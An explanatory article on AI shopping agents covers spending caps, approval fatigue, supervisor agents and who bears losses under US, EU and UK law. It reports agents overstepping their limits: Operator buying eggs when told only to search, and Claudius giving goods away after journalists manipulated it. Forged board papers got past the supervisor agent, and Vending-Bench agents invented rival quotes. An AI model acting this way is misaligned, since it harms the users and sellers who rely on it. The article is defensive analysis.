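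| List of approved sellers | Fake shops and payments to unknown accounts | Poor choices, and dishonest sellers on an approved marketplace |
| Approval by a person | Purchases the user doesn't want, if the person reads the request | Better products the agent passed over |
| Second agent as supervisor | Errors it can check against evidence | Errors that both agents tend to make |
| Log | Nothing by itself, but it helps to trace an error and prove it | Losses that nobody investigates |
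| Right to reverse the purchase | Lasting loss from an unwanted product | Sellers who vanish, and most travel bookings |

Spending limits mainly protect the user. They don't stop an agent from inventing a rival quote to get a discount from a seller, as several did in Vending-Bench, because the discount reduces what the agent spends.

### Forty purchases under a $50 limit

A limit of $50 per purchase doesn't cap a user's total loss, because it applies to each order separately and doesn't restrict the number of orders. If a faulty agent orders forty phone cases at $49 each, every order is within the limit and the user owes $1,960.

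A cumulative cap fixes this. Before each payment, software checks that

spending so far this week + full cost of this purchase ≤ weekly cap

With a weekly cap of $200, the first four phone cases go through for a total of $196. The software refuses the fifth because it would bring the total to $245. The user should keep the $50 limit as well, because it stops the agent from spending the whole $200 on one bad purchase.

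If a $200 weekly cap resets every Monday, an agent can spend $196 on Sunday and another $196 the next morning, so it is safer to count spending over the previous seven days. Delivery and tax should count toward the cap, and a $15 monthly subscription with a one-year contract should count as $180. Three agents with separate $200 caps can spend $600 between them unless the card issuer counts their purchases together.

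Payment software can enforce a spending cap by declining any charge above it, regardless of the model's reasoning. Telling the agent "never spend more than $200" is less reliable, because the model may add up wrongly, forget the instruction or give more weight to something it reads later. Some agents in Wajo's simulated shops overspent despite the user's budget.

Caps outside the model can also fail if they are missing or badly built. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects. The overruns were in fees for calling language models, not in shopping, and the largest loss was about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because people had complained about costs, so the collection doesn't show how common overruns are.

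Khan sorted these cases, along with 47 reports of missing features and similar gaps, by cause. Of the 110 entries, 27 involved agents that kept retrying a failed step, 12 involved software with no budget limit, and 11 involved agents that delegated work to other agents. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with Khan's sorting.

Shopping agents could easily have similar problems. A shop's page might freeze just after a payment goes through, leading the agent to order the same lamp again. The shop can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring repeats. Agents that share a budget can also overspend it. If two agents both see $60 left before either buys, each can make a $50 purchase, which puts the user $40 over. Khan reproduced this kind of error with computing costs. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with a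 simple counter, but in none of the 30 runs with a counter that only one agent could use at a time.

A hard cap can also waste money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that people who reach their usage limits on AI services complain of paying for unfinished work. A traveller with an $800 cap could have the same problem if her agent buys a nonrefundable $600 flight and then can't pay for the $250 hotel. The agent should price the whole trip before buying any of it.

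A list of approved sellers keeps an agent away from most fake shops. The payment software should check both the shop's name and the account that will receive the money, because an attacker may change only the account. The list also takes away some of the user's choice, for example by excluding small shops that nobody has added.

Ad buyers use cumulative caps too. On Google Ads, a shoe shop that sets an average daily budget of $50 may pay up to $100 on a busy day, but no more than $1,520 in a month (30.4 times the daily budget). If a bot site took 98% of a month's maximum spending, as in the earlier example, the shop would lose about $1,490 before the cap stopped the spending.

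### Do people still read what they approve?

Asking a user to approve each purchase protects her only if she reads the request. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to check the seller, exact item, quantity, total price and payment method every time. That is reasonable for one purchase a week, but few people would do it forty times a day.

Research on phone apps provides some evidence of whether people read requests before approving them. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, studied the screen that used to appear before a person installed an app, listing what the app would be able to do. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the screen during installation, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People probably pay more attention when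 spending money than when installing an app, so the share who read a payment request may well be higher.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Users who check an agent's purchases for mistakes may likewise miss a larger share of them as the agent improves and mistakes become rarer.

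The closest evidence on AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble. This works better for code than for payments because a programmer can often undo a bad edit.

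Fewer approval requests may therefore protect a user better. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month, two of which waste $40 each. If it asks about all of them and the user properly reads 17% of the requests, she prevents about $14 of losses on average. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, including one of the two wasteful ones, and she properly reads all ten requests, she prevents a $40 loss. The earlier rule for when to ask helps to choose those ten, although the agent may misjudge the risks.

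An ad campaign may have millions of placements, too many for buyers to approve individually, so somebody approves the plan instead. The Ad Context Protocol, for example, can hold an agent's order until a person approves it, before the campaign starts. That person can notice a budget of $50,000 where the firm meant $5,000, but can't tell which pages the ads will appear on or whether bots will view them.

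### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

Firms can also have a second agent supervise the first. Anthropic tried this in Project Vend, where an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees testing what it would let them do.

In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of the shop's customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. It also passed up a profitable sale. When offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said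 it would keep the request in mind, Anthropic reported.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person had to check them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared during this phase.

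Anthropic also added a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount would have cost only part of it. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the shop.

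Anthropic thinks the fixed procedures were among the most useful changes, and that the shop may have made money despite Cash's supervision. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, because the models, tools and instructions also changed, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Still, Cash's record of approvals and refunds is direct evidence that its supervision was weak.

Part of the problem was that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. If an agent makes ten bad decisions in a hundred, a supervisor that catches 80% of them leaves two, but one that shares most of the agent's weaknesses and catches only 20% leaves eight. Using a different model as the supervisor may help, though the supervisor's task probably matters more. Shimizu and colleagues' second model did well at the narrow task of checking whether the product information answered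 the shopper's main concern, while Cash had to judge persuasive messages from an agent that tended to please its customers.

The Wall Street Journal tested the shop with less friendly customers in late 2025. Nearly 70 journalists bargained with Claudius over Slack, according to Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another told it to stop charging, citing an invented company rule, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, which it gave away, and a live fish. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

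The newspaper then switched to the newer version, with Cash as supervisor. For a while Claudius refused discounts and unusual requests. Then a journalist showed it forged papers in which a company board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed the message on to Cash, which accepted it, and everything was free again.

The forgery worked because the agents relied on documents that a customer had supplied to decide who had authority. Ordinary software could have blocked any price change that didn't come from the owner's account, and any sale below cost that the owner hadn't approved. A supervisor that customers can persuade can't replace those two checks.

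### Records and returns

A log can show where an error began, but it can't stop a purchase. Six banks want an auditable record that starts with what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Payment mandates can supply part of that record. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep their own copies of their instructions, spending limits and approvals, which is sensible because the company that runs the agent may be at fault.

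A right to return goods is useful even when nobody can prove a fault. In the European Union and Britain, people who buy most goods online can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. An agent that buys the wrong lamp may therefore cost its user only the postage. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms for particular dates or made-to-order goods, and it doesn't help if the shop is fake. Returns could become expensive for shops if agents routinely ordered three lamps and sent two back.

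### When the user gave the agent the card

US law limits what people lose when somebody uses their card or account without authority. The limit is $50 for credit cards. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets a similar limit for debit cards and bank transfers if the customer reports the problem promptly, and higher limits if she doesn't.

Under the rules for that Act, however, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login details to the person who made it, even if that person exceeded her instructions. This exception ends once she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade body, warns that people may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Whether the exception covers AI agents is arguable, because the rules refer to a "person". An agent isn't one, but the company that runs it might count.

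Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler with his credit card, though he had told it only to search. The charge would count as authorised if Operator had real or apparent authority to use the card. Fowler's instruction suggests that it had no real authority. But he had logged it in to Instacart, where his card was saved, so Instacart had good reason to think the order was his. He also received the eggs, and under the credit card rules a use that benefits the cardholder isn't unauthorised. He would probably have had to pay the $31.43 if OpenAI and Instacart had both refused a refund.

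The payment method affects who bears the loss. A credit card customer in the United States can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, while someone who paid by bank transfer has much less protection. Six banks warn that agents may steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protections, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

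### Europe and Britain

Under the European Union's payment rules, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the customer consented to the payment. A bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record showing that somebody used her card or password doesn't by itself prove that she authorised the payment. But if she approved the amount and the shop on her phone, the bank can usually treat the payment as authorised, even if the agent made a bad choice.

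Another European rule could help people whose agents overspend. If a shop takes a payment that the customer authorised without an exact amount, and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. Someone who let an agent pay "whatever the taxi costs" and found a charge for €300 might qualify. Lawmakers wrote the rule in 2015, well before such shopping agents existed, so it's uncertain whether the rule covers them.

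European law offers less help against the companies that make agents. The new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 8 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not for money spent on the wrong item.

Britain kept most of the European payment rules, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. Credit card companies there also share liability when a shop breaks its contract for an item costing more than £100. That helps the buyer if the shop sends a broken television, but not if the agent orders a working one that is too big for the room.

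British officials are still working out how to handle AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named consent, disputes and liability for errors among the biggest issues, according to Pinsent Masons. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, says that payment law requires certainty about what somebody agreed to, but an AI system may respond differently to the same instruction. Online retailers are also waiting for answers. In a survey of 100 finance and risk managers, many were paying attention to shopping agents but far fewer felt they had the guidance to act, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

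### Contracts that move the loss

Some firms have already written terms that favour themselves over the customer when an agent causes a loss. Like Target, Wells Fargo treats any transaction that a customer's agent starts as authorised by the customer. Its terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, also disclaim any duty to monitor agents. From January 2027, JPMorgan Chase will treat customers who give an agent access to their accounts as having authorised everything it does, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

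These terms may change less than they appear to. American customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank can't use a contract to make a stranger's theft count as authorised. If the Act already doesn't protect customers from payments made by an agent that has their password, the new terms mostly repeat the law. They matter most in cases the law leaves unclear, such as when a planted instruction makes the customer's agent send money to a thief.

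JPMorgan and Citigroup also refuse to let outside agents log in with a customer's password. Bank of America is working with AI companies to make sure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* noted in October that no confirmed report shows customers have lost money to such agents. The banks have another reason to keep agents out, which is that an agent that moved idle savings to higher-interest accounts would help the customer but could cost the banks cheap deposits.

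In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect US cardholders "in the future" from charges caused by an agent's error. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with the company and must send it a record of what the cardholder authorised. The cover applies only if the purchase differs from that record and the cardholder has first tried to return it. It may not apply to vague requests such as "best" or "really nice".

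Someone who authorised a blue size 9 shoe and got a red one should therefore qualify. Someone whose agent misunderstood her and who approved the mistaken record probably wouldn't, because the purchase matches what she approved. The cover is well suited to an agent that gets an order wrong, but it has a bigger gap, which is that it might not help when the agent had no permission to order at all. In the case of the eggs, Fowler asked only for a search, so he never authorised a purchase that an agent could have reported.

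### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks warned of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of dispute procedures that leave out some of the companies involved. A traditional card dispute is mainly between the customer, the shop and their banks, so the company that runs the agent may have no part in it, even if its software caused the mistake.

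The banks propose that liability should reflect where a risk or error enters the transaction, and that every company involved should take part in the dispute. These principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that the group plans a further paper on how to apply them. Banks handle many of the disputes, so they would benefit if AI companies paid for more of them. The proposal may still be fair, but the banks' interest is a reason to look closely at how the next paper divides the costs.

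### A firm answers for its own bot

Courts have an easier task when a firm's chatbot misleads a customer. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

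In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is persuasive. Air Canada chose the chatbot and could correct it, while Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to doubt one part of the site more than another.

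The same reasoning can work against users. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent accepts $140, although she had told it not to go below $150. In most American states, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A buyer who couldn't have known about her limit may be entitled to the bicycle for $140. She would then have to seek the missing $10 from the company that made her agent, and the company's terms may rule that out.

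### Who should pay?

The case for making users pay for wrong purchases is that they know what they want. A user can add "size 10" or "under $70 including delivery" to her instructions in a few seconds, and nobody else can do it for her. If somebody else paid for every wrong purchase, she would have less reason to be clear, and some users would report purchases they regretted as agent errors.

But users can't improve the agent. Suppose an agent makes $40 purchases and gets 2% of them wrong, for an average loss of 80 cents per purchase. Its maker could add a check that costs 5 cents per purchase and reduces the errors to 0.5%, for an average loss of 20 cents. The check is worthwhile, but a maker that doesn't bear the losses benefits only if customers notice the improvement. Someone who makes 50 purchases a year would see about one error a year with the old agent and one every four years with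 the new one, so they could easily go a year without noticing a difference.

A maker that pays for errors would quickly notice that spending 5 cents per purchase saves it 60 cents. This is the strongest reason for makers to bear the losses from misread instructions and ignored limits. However, makers might protect themselves by asking users to approve everything, and users would soon stop reading the requests. Small companies might also be unable to cover the losses from a serious failure that affected thousands of users on the same day.

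Merchants control their prices, descriptions and deliveries. If a shop adds a fee after the agent has agreed to pay, or sends a dim lamp it advertised as bright, making the shop bear the loss gives it a reason to stop. It makes much less sense to charge the shop for a mistake over an instruction it never saw. The shop could protect itself only by raising prices or blocking agents, and blocking would also turn away customers whose agents work well.

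The banks' principle that whoever made the error should bear the loss therefore seems right, but investigating a $31 grocery order could cost more than the order itself. Britain avoids some of that expense for one kind of fraud. Since October 2024, when a scammer tricks somebody into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving banks have generally had to refund the victim up to £85,000 and split the cost equally. They must do so even if neither is at fault, which gives both a reason to prevent scams. Agent makers and card issuers could share small losses in a similar way and investigate only large ones in detail. For large losses, any company that failed to keep the records it was responsible for could bear the loss by default, since otherwise a company at fault would benefit from deleting them.
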